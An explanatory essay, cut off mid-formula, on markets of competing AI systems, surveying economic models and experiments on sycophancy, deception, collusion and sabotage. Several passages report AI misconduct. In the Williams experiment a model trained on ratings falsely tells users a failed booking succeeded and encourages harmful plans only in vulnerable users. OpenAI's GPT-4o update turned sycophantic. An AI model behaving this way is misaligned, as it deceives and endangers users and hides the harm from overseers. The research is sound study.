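# Markets of competing AI systems and the hostile or manipulative behaviour they can produce

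## How AI systems come to compete, and the conduct at issue

AI systems compete when their owners earn money from one system winning over another. A company that sells a chatbot earns more if people choose it over a rival's, and a retailer that uses software to set prices earns more if the software draws shoppers away from competitors. Until recently, people did most of this work themselves, such as writing advertisements, choosing prices and haggling with suppliers. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, now do some of it. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as setting prices, sending messages or buying goods, to reach a goal.

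An AI system under pressure to win might use methods that its customers, its owner or the public would object to. For example, it might lie about a product, flatter a user into staying, sabotage a rival's work, or agree with rivals on a high price. But one could reasonably expect the opposite, because sellers ordinarily treat customers well when competition lets those customers leave. Which effect is stronger plausibly depends on what the systems compete for, how they acquire that goal, and how much of their conduct customers can see.

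### Three layers of competition

Developers compete for users, and in late 2026 the most visible contest is over personal agents, which carry out online tasks for their users. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched an agent called Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened it to the $20 tier on December 2 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Their main rival is Muse, from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in its first six weeks (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

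OpenAI sells subscriptions, while Meta gives Muse away, except to people who want more usage or more advanced models, and plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. So OpenAI gains when a user keeps paying, and Meta will gain when a user buys something. Shopping is already the most common use of Muse, with an average purchase of over $200. A user can keep paying or buying without being well served, though a badly served user may well cancel or stop buying. Osmonbekov also points out that Meta's arrangement gives it more influence over which sellers people discover.

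Businesses use AI to win customers or audiences from other businesses. Major retailers, for example, run "agentic pricing" systems from vendors such as Revionics to change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Competition can also be for votes or engagement. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by the computer scientists Batu El and James Zou, opens its abstract with companies that write persuasive advertisements, election campaigns that tune their messages to gain votes, and influencers who use language models to boost engagement (abstract reproduced in Language Log's post *"Moloch's bargain"?*). Engagement means measured use of a product or a piece of content, such as clicks, likes, messages sent, time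 spent and return visits.

Finally, agents trade or bargain directly with other agents, and a deal can close without anyone reading the offer. This already happens in online advertising, where advertisers' and publishers' software bid against each other in auctions that clear in milliseconds. Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max set bids and allocate budgets by themselves, though Reid and colleagues note that agents built on language models had not yet entered those auctions. In procurement, only one side has automated. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate on behalf of Walmart with suppliers, which still use human negotiators. Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that would let a shopper's agent deal securely with a shop's agent.

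People disagree about how near a large economy of agents is. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) see one emerging without a plan, with few barriers between it and the human economy and with transactions too fast and numerous for direct human oversight. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicts in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that some institutions will come to consist only of agents where agents beat people on speed or cost. But when Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose and tightly scripted their customer-facing agents. Evidence about how agents deal with each other therefore relies heavily on simulation.

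The layers overlap in practice. Muse competes with Dots for users, and under Meta's plans it would also bargain with the agents of shops.

### How a goal of profit or engagement enters a system

A language model has no built-in goal of increasing anyone's sales, but that goal can come from the instructions a business gives it, from training on feedback, or from a company's choice of which version to release.

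The simplest way to make AI systems compete is to instruct them to. A business writes its agent's instructions in ordinary language, and the model receives that text with each new task. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary marketplace in which every seller tells its agent to maximise the seller's profit margin. What the seller leaves out matters as much as what it writes because, as they point out, an agent does not automatically know an organisation's standards of conduct and faces no real consequences for breaking them. Anthropic makes the same point with the request "buy me new shoes", which carries unspoken limits on size, budget and timing that an agent may ignore if it takes the words literally.

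Training on feedback works more slowly but changes a model more deeply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and the developer updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The model therefore drifts towards whatever the ratings measure. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the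 clicks had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The same episode illustrates how a company chooses which version to release. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives a small share of users the candidate model and compares their ratings and usage patterns with everyone else's. The candidate did well. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it had to decide whether to hold back a well-liked model because of a few people's impressions. It released the model, began rolling it back three days later, and afterwards said the launch had been the wrong call.

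A company that repeatedly picks the better-liked of two versions of an AI system can end up with a product that seeks approval, even if nobody instructed or trained it to. Selection continues after release, because businesses keep the agent that earns more and drop the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such selection pressures among the conditions that lead to problems in groups of AI agents.

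OpenAI's sycophantic update is good evidence that user feedback and the choice between versions can change how a widely used product treats people. It is much weaker evidence of how strongly competition pushes companies to change products in either way, because OpenAI did not attribute the update to competition, and a thumbs-up measures neither revenue nor time spent.

The difference between the routes also affects how to interpret experiments. A business can delete an instruction in seconds, but a tendency that comes from training is part of the model and may show up in tasks unrelated to sales. An experiment that only tells an agent to maximise profit therefore tests the effect of the instruction, not the effect of years of training and selection for profit.

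### Proxies, externalities and races to the bottom

All three routes give the system a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want but can diverge from it. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone when they read it, which is often but not always a sign that it helped. Usage figures in an A/B test have the same weakness, since people return to a product both because it is useful and because they find it hard to stop using. An instruction to maximise margin is a proxy for what the owner wants, which presumably also includes avoiding lawsuits. It is also a proxy for what buyers want, but only as long as they can judge the goods. Once a seller finds a claim that raises sales and that buyers cannot check, sales are no longer a reliable sign that buyers are satisfied.

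An externality is a harm or benefit to someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. Proxy objectives measure the wrong thing about the people a system serves, whereas externalities affect people the measure leaves out. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an organisation lets a team of agents share one daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent does best at its own task by drawing freely, so the pool runs out well before the reset, and even the agents that used little have to stop. False listings can deplete buyers' trust in a marketplace in the same way, since each one makes honest listings a bit harder to believe.

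Economists describe where such situations settle with the idea of a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two sellers each decide whether to describe their goods honestly or to exaggerate, with these invented profits:

| | Seller B is honest | Seller B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A is honest | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
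| Seller A exaggerates | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If both sellers are honest, either can raise its earnings from 10 to 12 by exaggerating. If both exaggerate, a seller that turns honest on its own drops from 7 to 6. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to exaggerate, although if both were honest, both would earn more and buyers would know what they were getting. The process that leads there is called a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers a standard to keep up, and all of them, or their customers, end up worse off.

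In *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander (2014) called traps of this kind "Moloch". The name comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the ancient god stands for whatever keeps a civilisation producing things that nobody in it wants.

Not every market contains such a trap. If the 12 in the table were a 9, perhaps because buyers catch exaggeration quickly and leave, honesty would also be an equilibrium. The argument that every competitor must eventually make any sacrifice that brings an advantage assumes something close to perfect competition, and many firms have enough loyal customers or spare money to turn down a profitable abuse. Economists have built formal models of when competition between AI providers protects users.

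A Nash equilibrium is not always bad for customers, either. When sellers of similar goods compete on price, the equilibrium is usually a low price, which buyers like and sellers would prefer to avoid. Customers lose if sellers cooperate to keep prices high, but they also lose if sellers fail to cooperate on being honest.

### Who bears the harm

The conduct at issue can be sorted by who loses from it. Customers lose through deception and manipulation. Deception gives them a false belief, for example about a product's quality. Manipulation steers their choices through flattery, guilt or pressure, and may involve no false statement. Sycophancy can be either. Telling a user that a weak business plan is brilliant is deception, while warmly agreeing with a user's anger may be manipulation to keep them in the conversation.

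An AI system can harm a rival through sabotage or exploitation. Sabotage damages the rival's ability to compete, for instance by shutting down its software or locking it out of its accounts. Exploitation leaves the rival running and takes advantage of it. Reid and colleagues describe several ways an agent could do this in bargaining. It could misstate its position to get a deal, behave well until the other side trusts it and then cheat when the stakes are highest, or find a flaw in the other side's agent and build a strategy around it. A capable model facing a weaker one is best placed to find and use such a flaw.

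Some conduct harms the market as a whole. In collusion, sellers keep prices above the level that one-off competition between them would produce. They can do so explicitly, by agreeing in messages, or tacitly, by reacting to each other's prices without any agreement. Reid and colleagues observe that an owner whose agent colludes usually profits from it, and so has little reason to look for collusion. A market can also collapse, either because sellers undercut each other until none can cover its costs or because buyers stop trusting any listing and stay away. This can happen without any single agent doing anything outrageous. Anthropic warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent may compound across many, particularly because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same decision in the same situation.

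Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. They call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion when agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where people do not want them to. Common standards and better communication can fix much miscoordination. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that conflict and collusion are harder to fix because they follow directly from agents pursuing their own payoff, and that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift into them whatever safety training they have had. This is a strong claim that treats agents as maximisers of a fixed payoff, and experiments are needed to find out how far that describes a language model whose developer has also trained it to be honest.

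"Hostile" here describes what a system does and to whom, without presupposing malice. Reid and colleagues likewise use words like "negotiating" and "colluding" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like understanding or intent. Hostile conduct can also occur without a malfunction. Researchers use "misalignment" for behaviour that departs from what an AI system's users or developers intend, or from accepted norms such as honesty, but an agent that overcharges a stranger may be doing exactly what its owner hoped. Hammond and colleagues stress that if owners' interests diverge, making each agent faithful to its own owner is not enough to prevent conflict.

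### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have come at these questions in quite different ways, and each method can answer a different one:

- Economic models work out when competition for users should reward honest or helpful systems and when it should reward the reverse, given stated assumptions about what users notice.
- Training experiments, in which researchers train a language model on the preferences of an audience or a client, can tell whether learning to win makes a model less truthful.
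- Pricing experiments put AI sellers in a repeated game and record whether prices settle above the competitive level, with or without messages between the sellers.
- Simulated businesses give an agent a shop to run over a long period, so that researchers can see which tactics it turns to when it has many options and a profit target.
- Simulated marketplaces let sellers misreport quality, which makes it possible to test whether reviews, reputations or penalties keep them honest.
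- Conflict experiments give agents incompatible tasks on shared systems and record whether they sabotage each other or find a truce.
- Studies of deployed chatbots, companion apps among them, can tell whether products that depend on engagement already manipulate real users.
- Data from real markets, where pricing software and trading agents already operate, can tell whether effects from the laboratory appear when actual money and customers are involved.

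## What economic models predict when AI systems compete for users

Take two chatbots that share 100 users, and suppose each has to choose between honesty and flattery. Sixty users pick whichever chatbot flatters them and 40 pick whichever is more accurate. If both chatbots behave the same way, the users split evenly:

| | Chatbot B is honest | Chatbot B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A is honest | A has 50, B has 50 | A has 40, B has 60 |
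| Chatbot A flatters | A has 60, B has 40 | A has 50, B has 50 |

The chatbots face much the same problem as the two sellers who could exaggerate. Flattery gains a chatbot 10 users whatever its rival does, so both flatter, and each ends up with the 50 users it would have had if both were honest. But if an honest answer is worth 10 to each user and a flattering one 6, the total value to users falls from 1,000 to 600. The 40 users who wanted accuracy lose too, because neither chatbot offers it any more.

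By the same arithmetic, both chatbots would be honest if 40 users preferred flattery and 60 preferred accuracy. So it matters why people pick the flattering chatbot. Some may enjoy flattery and know what they are getting, in which case a value of 6 is arguably too low. Others may mistake agreement for accuracy, and better information would change their choice. If a comparison site showed the difference to 15 of the 60 users who preferred flattery in the original example, the split would become 45 to 55 and both chatbots would become honest.

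A third chatbot also changes the result. If all three flatter, each has about 33 users, but one that switches to honesty would get all 40 users who want accuracy. The stable outcome is one honest chatbot with 40 users and two flattering ones with 30 each.

Economists and computer scientists have developed more detailed versions of this game. Some versions predict that competition harms users and others that it protects them, mostly because their assumptions differ about what leads users to choose a system and what users can judge.

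### Tricks that win attention and costs that buyers miss

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who compete for a place in a platform's recommendations. The creators are not necessarily AI systems, but an AI agent that writes posts or advertisements would face the same incentives. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality, which readers like, and how much to use tricks such as clickbait or outrage, which readers dislike. Both raise engagement, and tricks are the cheaper way to do it. In the simplest version:

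- A reader's benefit is quality − tricks/t + α, where t is the reader's tolerance for tricks and α is the value of a post that took no effort.
- A post's engagement is quality + tricks.
- A creator's cost is quality + γ × tricks, where γ is between 0 and 1.

The platform shows each reader the post with the highest engagement, excluding any that would leave the reader worse off than reading nothing. The creator of that post earns 1.

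In equilibrium, creators choose their level of effort at random, but they always use tricks to raise engagement and add just enough quality to stop the reader from leaving. With t and α both equal to 1, a post with 1.5 units of tricks has 0.5 units of quality, and the reader's benefit is 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. Higher-quality posts therefore also contain more tricks.

Readers can therefore be worse off with engagement-based recommendations than with random ones. With random recommendations, creators gain nothing from effort, so they post the zero-effort version and readers get a benefit of 1. With engagement-based recommendations, any post with more than one unit of tricks leaves the reader no better off than not reading.

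Making tricks more expensive can also lower the quality that readers consume. A creator can earn at most 1, so it never spends more than that. If tricks are free, spending 1 pays for up to 1 unit of quality. If a unit of tricks costs half as much as a unit of quality, spending 1 pays for only a third of a unit of quality, because the accompanying tricks use up the rest.

Finally, a platform that rewards engagement can end up with less engagement than one that rewards quality. Ranking by engagement produces the most engagement from a fixed set of posts, but creators change what they post in response to the ranking. Suppose 50 readers tolerate tricks and 50 leave when they see them. Two creators each choose between a plain post, which holds any reader for 5 minutes, and a trick post, which holds the tolerant readers for 6. A creator earns 1 per reader, and a plain post costs 40 to make while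 a trick post costs 10.

If the platform ranks by engagement, tricks pay better whatever the rival does:

- Against a plain rival, a trick post takes the 50 tolerant readers and makes a profit of 40, while a second plain post gets half of all readers and makes 10.
- Against a trick rival, another trick post gets 25 readers and makes 15, while a plain post gets the 50 intolerant readers and makes 10.

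Both creators use tricks, half the readers leave, and total engagement is 300 minutes. If the platform ranks by quality, a plain post ranks above a trick post for every reader, so both creators write plain posts and total engagement is 500 minutes. These numbers are invented, but Immorlica and colleagues also find higher engagement under quality ranking in a version of their model where readers differ in tolerance. They note that ranking by quality is an idealised benchmark, since a platform often can't observe quality directly.

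Their evidence from real content is fairly weak. In a survey where 1,730 Twitter users rated posts in their feeds, angrier tweets got somewhat more likes (a rank correlation of 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one). Their analysis treats anger as the trick and likes as the measure of quality, but likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the correlation may only mean that anger attracts likes.

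*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, models buyers who, unlike these readers, don't all know exactly what they are getting. Suppose a printer costs 100 to make, and sellers can earn an extra 40 on ink from each naive buyer, who doesn't think about ink when choosing a printer. If three in four buyers are naive, sellers expect to earn 30 per customer on ink, so competition lowers the printer's price to 70. Savvy buyers take the cheap printer and avoid the overpriced ink.

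An honest seller that charges 100 for the printer, sells ink at cost and tells everyone about the trick gains no customers by doing so. A buyer who understands the trick does best by buying a rival's printer for 70 and avoiding the rival's ink. Competition removes the sellers' excess profit here, but the hidden charge remains. Something similar could plausibly happen with a free AI assistant that steers users towards sellers who pay it a fee. Users who learn about the steering might keep using the free assistant and check prices elsewhere instead of paying for an honest one.

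### Why a better predictor can serve users worse

Competition can also fail users without tricks or hidden costs. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) models providers that compete for market share by offering predictions. Each user chooses a provider whose prediction is right for them, picking at random if there are several.

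Suppose three providers compete for users, 60% of whom need the answer "yes" and 40% of whom need "no", and the providers cannot tell the two groups apart. The best single predictor answers "yes" to everybody and is wrong 40% of the time. But the three providers behave like the chatbots above. Two answer "yes" and one answers "no", so every user can find a correct prediction.

Now suppose better data lets providers divide users into two equally large groups. In the first group, 60% need "no" and 40% need "yes". In the second, 80% need "yes" and 20% need "no". The best single predictor's error rate falls to 30%. Providers still offer both answers in the first group, but all three answer "yes" in the second, because each then gets 33% of the group's users, while a provider that switched to "no" would get only 20%. The share of all users who can't get the right answer from any provider therefore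 rises from 0 to 10%, even though the technology has improved.

In general, with m providers and two possible answers, providers abandon a minority once it makes up less than 1/m of its group. Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated competition on a standard image-recognition task, using features from existing neural networks. They again found cases where better features left users with more errors.

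Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, find a similar effect when platforms choose which AI model to offer from a shared pool. Their example has two platforms and two equally large groups of users. One model scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, while another scores 0.85 and 0.80. Each platform adopts a different model, each group uses the one that suits it better, and the average score is 0.85. When a third model with broad appeal enters the pool, both platforms switch to it and the average falls to 0.84. The example was built to produce a drop, so it shows that the effect is possible but gives little indication of its size.

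In these models, competition harms users because providers crowd into the largest segment and neglect the rest. No provider deceives anyone, so this harm is different from manipulation.

More providers can also reduce the number of neglected users. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, use nearly the same set-up and reach a much more favourable conclusion. They show that when there are two providers, each one's market share is the average of its accuracy and the share of users for whom it alone is right. Suppose two providers are both right for the same 80 users out of 100. Each serves 40, and the other 20 get no correct prediction. If one provider switches to a predictor that is right for only 75 users, including 15 whom both had missed, its share rises from 40 to 45. Its rival's share also rises, from 40 to 50, because the two now overlap less. Ninety-five users get a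 correct prediction instead of 80, even though one provider became less accurate.

In Einav and Rosenfeld's experiments, the share of users served usually peaked with only a few providers and after one round of updates. This is consistent with the earlier result because Jagadeesan and colleagues hold the number of providers fixed and improve the data, whereas Einav and Rosenfeld mainly ask what happens when providers respond to each other and more of them enter. Both assume that users can tell which prediction is right for them, which is reasonable for a song recommendation but much less so for a medical diagnosis. Einav and Rosenfeld also assume that providers know a lot about each other's predictions.

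### When rival biases cancel out

The most ambitious argument that competition protects users assumes that every provider may be biased. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who must choose an action without knowing a relevant fact that the AI providers know more about. Each provider has its own preferences about what the user does and commits to a way of conversing, much as a company releases a trained model. Users then respond as well as they can.

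The result rests on a condition about preferences. Write u(a, y) for the user's payoff when she takes action a and the fact turns out to be y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for provider i's payoff. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every fact

$$\left| \sum_{i} w_i\, U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

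In words, some weighted average of the providers' payoffs matches the user's payoff up to a constant, with an error of at most ε. The set of all weighted averages of the providers' payoffs is called their convex hull. The condition can hold even if no single provider's payoff matches the user's, as long as the providers' biases differ enough to cancel out.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Here is a version with numbers. Half of the patients need drug A and half need drug B. The doctor gets 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each company also cares about patients to that extent, but gets an extra 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug:

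| Payoff | Needs A, gets A | Needs A, gets B | Needs B, gets A | Needs B, gets B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Company A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Company B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of the companies | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Subtracting 1 from the bottom row gives exactly the doctor's payoffs, so the condition holds with ε = 0. Yet companies A and B would each prefer to have their own drug prescribed to every patient.

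Suppose the doctor tries both systems and then uses whichever gives her the best results. If she prescribes the right drug a fraction q of the time, the two companies' average payoffs add up to 2q + 2. Either company could make its system fully honest. The doctor would then choose that system over anything less accurate, each company would sell to half the patients, and the honest company would get 1 + 1 = 2. So in equilibrium each company must get at least 2, or it would switch to honesty. Their payoffs must then add up to at least 4, which is possible only if q = 1, meaning the doctor always prescribes the right drug.

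Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. In each, the benchmark is what the user could get from an ideal adviser:

- A user who consults all the providers gets within 2ε of what one perfectly aligned provider would give her, as long as such a provider could teach her the best action.
- A user who sometimes makes mistakes still gets close to the best result possible, if she reports her beliefs honestly and her own information overlaps enough with the providers'. The guarantee shrinks with the error in what she learns and with the number of options. For example, her own mistakes cost at most about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 if she has ten options and her consistency (a parameter called λ) is 50.
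- A user who tests the providers and then picks one, like the doctor, gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, without further assumptions about who knows what.

To test how likely the condition is to hold, Collina and colleagues simulated 100 providers by rewording a prompt about moral judgements or film ratings 100 times. The best weighted combination had about half the error of the best single provider on the moral judgements, and about 25% to 30% of that provider's error on the film ratings. These results are encouraging for biases that resemble random noise, but rewording a prompt does not imitate a commercial interest well.

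Even if each provider's errors are independent and average out to zero, the paper's formula guarantees an ε of 0.1 with 95% confidence only with about 415 providers, when there are ten actions and ten possible facts. Far fewer may be enough. Real developers are few, and they use similar data and training methods, so their errors are presumably correlated.

### Where the protection breaks down

The condition fails if every provider is biased in the same direction. Suppose a user has to decide whether to keep chatting or stop, and each is the right choice half of the time. She gets 1 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise. Every provider gets the same, plus 2 if she keeps chatting. Any weighted average of the providers' payoffs then includes that extra 2. A constant can't remove it, because it is added only when she keeps chatting. The best constant still leaves ε = 1, so the theorem guarantees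 her at least 1 − 2 = −1, which is worthless because she can't get less than 0.

The bad outcome is also stable. If all the providers always urge her to stay and she has no better information, she stays, and each provider gets 2.5 on average. A provider that told her honestly when to stop would become her favourite adviser, but its payoff would drop to 2.

Providers in this economic model care about what the user does, regardless of who advised her, whereas a real company earns money mainly from sessions with its own product. An honest company might therefore still gain by taking users from its rivals, even if each user chats less. But this only works if users notice that the other products waste their time. In that case, users' own judgement protects them, as in the example of the two chatbots, rather than the cancelling of biases.

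*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users who differ from each other. In its model, personalisation protects users, although it might seem to make manipulation easier. In a special case of the model, two providers know something that both Ann and Ben would like to know. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if Ann acts on the truth and 2/3 if Ben stays uninformed. For Provider 2 the roles are swapped, so it gets 1/3 if Ben acts on the truth and 2/3 if Ann stays uninformed.

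If each provider must treat everybody alike, both stay silent, because silence gives each 2/3 and speaking up would inform both users and give each provider only 1/3. If providers can tailor their answers, provider 1 gains by telling only Ann and provider 2 gains by telling only Ben, so both users end up informed. More generally, if each user's interests match a weighted combination of what the providers want from that user, every user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information all the providers share.

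This result has the same weaknesses as the original theory. Users have to work out how useful each provider is to them, and the providers' biases have to cancel out for each user separately. If every provider wants Ann to stay online longer, tailoring answers to her doesn't help her. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model is idealised. They note that users must update their beliefs correctly, and that equilibria of such games are computationally hard to find even in simpler settings.

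### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

In the example of the two chatbots, flattery wins because some users choose it, but sycophancy can also arise when nobody rewards it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company whose AI is less reliable on some topic than advertised. Users don't know whether the AI falls short. The company wants it to look as reliable as advertised because it competes for users who go to the assistant they believe is best.

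A reliable adviser has strong evidence, which often leads it to answers far from what the user already believed, while an adviser with weak evidence should stay closer to the user's view. An unreliable AI that wants to look reliable therefore has a basic incentive to move further from the user's view than its evidence justifies, rather than to agree with the user.

Suppose a user thinks her house is worth 300,000 and the AI's best estimate is 310,000. Reliability measures, from 0 to 1, how much weight an adviser can put on its own evidence. The AI's true reliability is 0.3, but it is advertised as 0.97. If she never checks answers, the optimal policy multiplies the difference between the AI's estimate and hers by the square root of 0.97/0.3, or about 1.8, so the AI reports 318,000. If she checks a quarter of all answers at random, it reports about 311,900, and if she checks every answer,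 it still reports about 310,600. Some exaggeration always benefits the AI, because a very small amount is almost impossible to detect even with a check, yet it makes the answers look noticeably more like those of a reliable AI.

Sycophancy appears when users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. A check tends to hurt an unreliable AI even if it reported honestly, since its answers are usually further from the truth. The company therefore gains by having the AI give answers closer to what the user already believes, because these attract fewer checks. With the same reliabilities, and a chance of checking that rises from zero for unsurprising answers to a quarter for very surprising ones, the AI shifts its answer towards the user's view about 85% of the time and exaggerates the rest of the time.

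Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes honest reporting the company's best policy. If they are right about the incentive, a developer that stops rewarding agreement during training, for instance by ignoring the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI partly blamed for its sycophantic update, would remove one cause of sycophancy but still have an incentive to flatter. That incentive fades as the AI's true reliability approaches the advertised one, which suggests that modest advertising would help. The argument is purely theoretical, and it assumes that a company fine-tunes how its AI reports on each topic and cares only about looking as good as advertised. The model also includes no rival companies and uses competition only to explain why reputation matters.

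Users might also learn to discount flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes a model in which two people with opposite leanings consult the same sycophantic AI. Suppose the AI's evidence points to 50, but it tells the person who leans low 45 and the person who leans high 55. If both expect a slant of 5, they correct for it and arrive at 50, so the flattery does no harm. If the slant unexpectedly grows to 10, they hear 40 and 60, still correct by only 5, and disagree, concluding 45 and 55. In this model, sycophancy misleads people when there is more of it than they expect, or when they are naive about it. The model fits the paper's experiment, in which advice from an ordinary sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

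The same work provides some evidence on whether the market rewards flattery, which the example of the two chatbots assumed. On the supply side, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 AI models from 17 companies. All the models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there was no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. On the demand side, participants who talked to a chatbot instructed to be extra sycophantic found it slightly less useful than the ordinary version (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

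This is evidence against a race towards ever more flattery, at least for the economic decisions in the experiment, but it is compatible with a market that has already settled on too much flattery. The experiment had no version that was less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, so it doesn't show whether an honest competitor would win or lose users.

### The assumptions that separate the two camps

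The optimistic and pessimistic models would probably predict the same result under the same assumptions, so the disagreement is mostly about which assumptions describe AI markets.

The models differ most in whether a provider wins users by serving them well. In the optimistic models, users compare providers by the results they would get from each. People can do this reasonably well for computer code, which they can run, and for films, which they can watch. It is much harder with advice about a relationship or a career, where the consequences may take years to appear and users never learn what a different answer would have led to. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, even readers who judge every post perfectly do badly, because the platform ranks posts by engagement and readers can only accept or refuse what it shows them.

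The effect of competition also depends on whether the providers' interests conflict. Companies that each want to sell their own drug have opposing biases, which competition can offset. Companies that all want longer sessions, more subscriptions or more purchases share a bias. Adding another company with the same business model does not cancel that bias, though adding one with a different source of income might. Since a single AI market can contain both kinds of interest, competition could make an assistant more honest about which product to buy but no less likely to push the user to buy something.

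The models of protection also assume that providers compete each time without coordinating. In the example with Ann and Ben, each provider would earn 2/3 if both stayed silent, but competition drives them to inform users and earn only 1/3. Providers that meet repeatedly would have a reason to stay silent, just as sellers in repeated pricing games have a reason to keep prices high.

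## Experiments that train language models to win an audience or a contract

In the economic models, a provider already knows which conduct wins users. A language model has to learn this, and its developer has usually already trained it towards honesty. Researchers have trained language models to win approval, votes, sales or contracts and compared their conduct before and after. Other language models nearly always play the customers, so the results depend heavily on what those models detect and favour.

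### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment of this kind, without rival models, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, the updated model talked to more users and the process repeated.

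The model behaved well in almost all conversations at the start. Within a few rounds it had picked up a different kind of misconduct in each of four settings:

- Users who wanted to book a ticket couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether they should travel.
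- Users who treated the model as a therapist wanted support for plans that involved drugs, theft or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users who were unsure about trying something harmful had a good experience if they went ahead, which improved their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users who asked about politics liked agreement. The model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

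Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour and simulated users who rewarded it, so it isn't very surprising that they found it. In a more informative variation on the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful plans, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from cues in their background and encouraged harmful plans only with them. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

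A company that trains on ratings could therefore harm a small group of customers without seeing much change in its averages. Simulations can't measure how many real users rate chatbots this way, but OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update later suggested that real thumbs-up clicks can push a model in a similar direction.

### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and posts

*Moloch's Bargain*, released by El and Zou in October 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a contest between two messages. A model writes a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign speech from a political candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. El and Zou instruct it to win customers, votes or likes while staying faithful to the source. They trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

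For each source text, the model writes two messages, and 20 simulated people each choose one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays all 20 based on short biographies, some of which describe film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compare two ways of learning from the votes. In rejection fine-tuning, they keep the message with more votes and discard the other. If x is the source text and y⁺ the winning message, training reduces the loss

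$$L_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)\right]$$

Here π_θ(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to the winning message. Raising that probability lowers the loss. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages. If fₖ stands for the written thoughts of person k, the loss is

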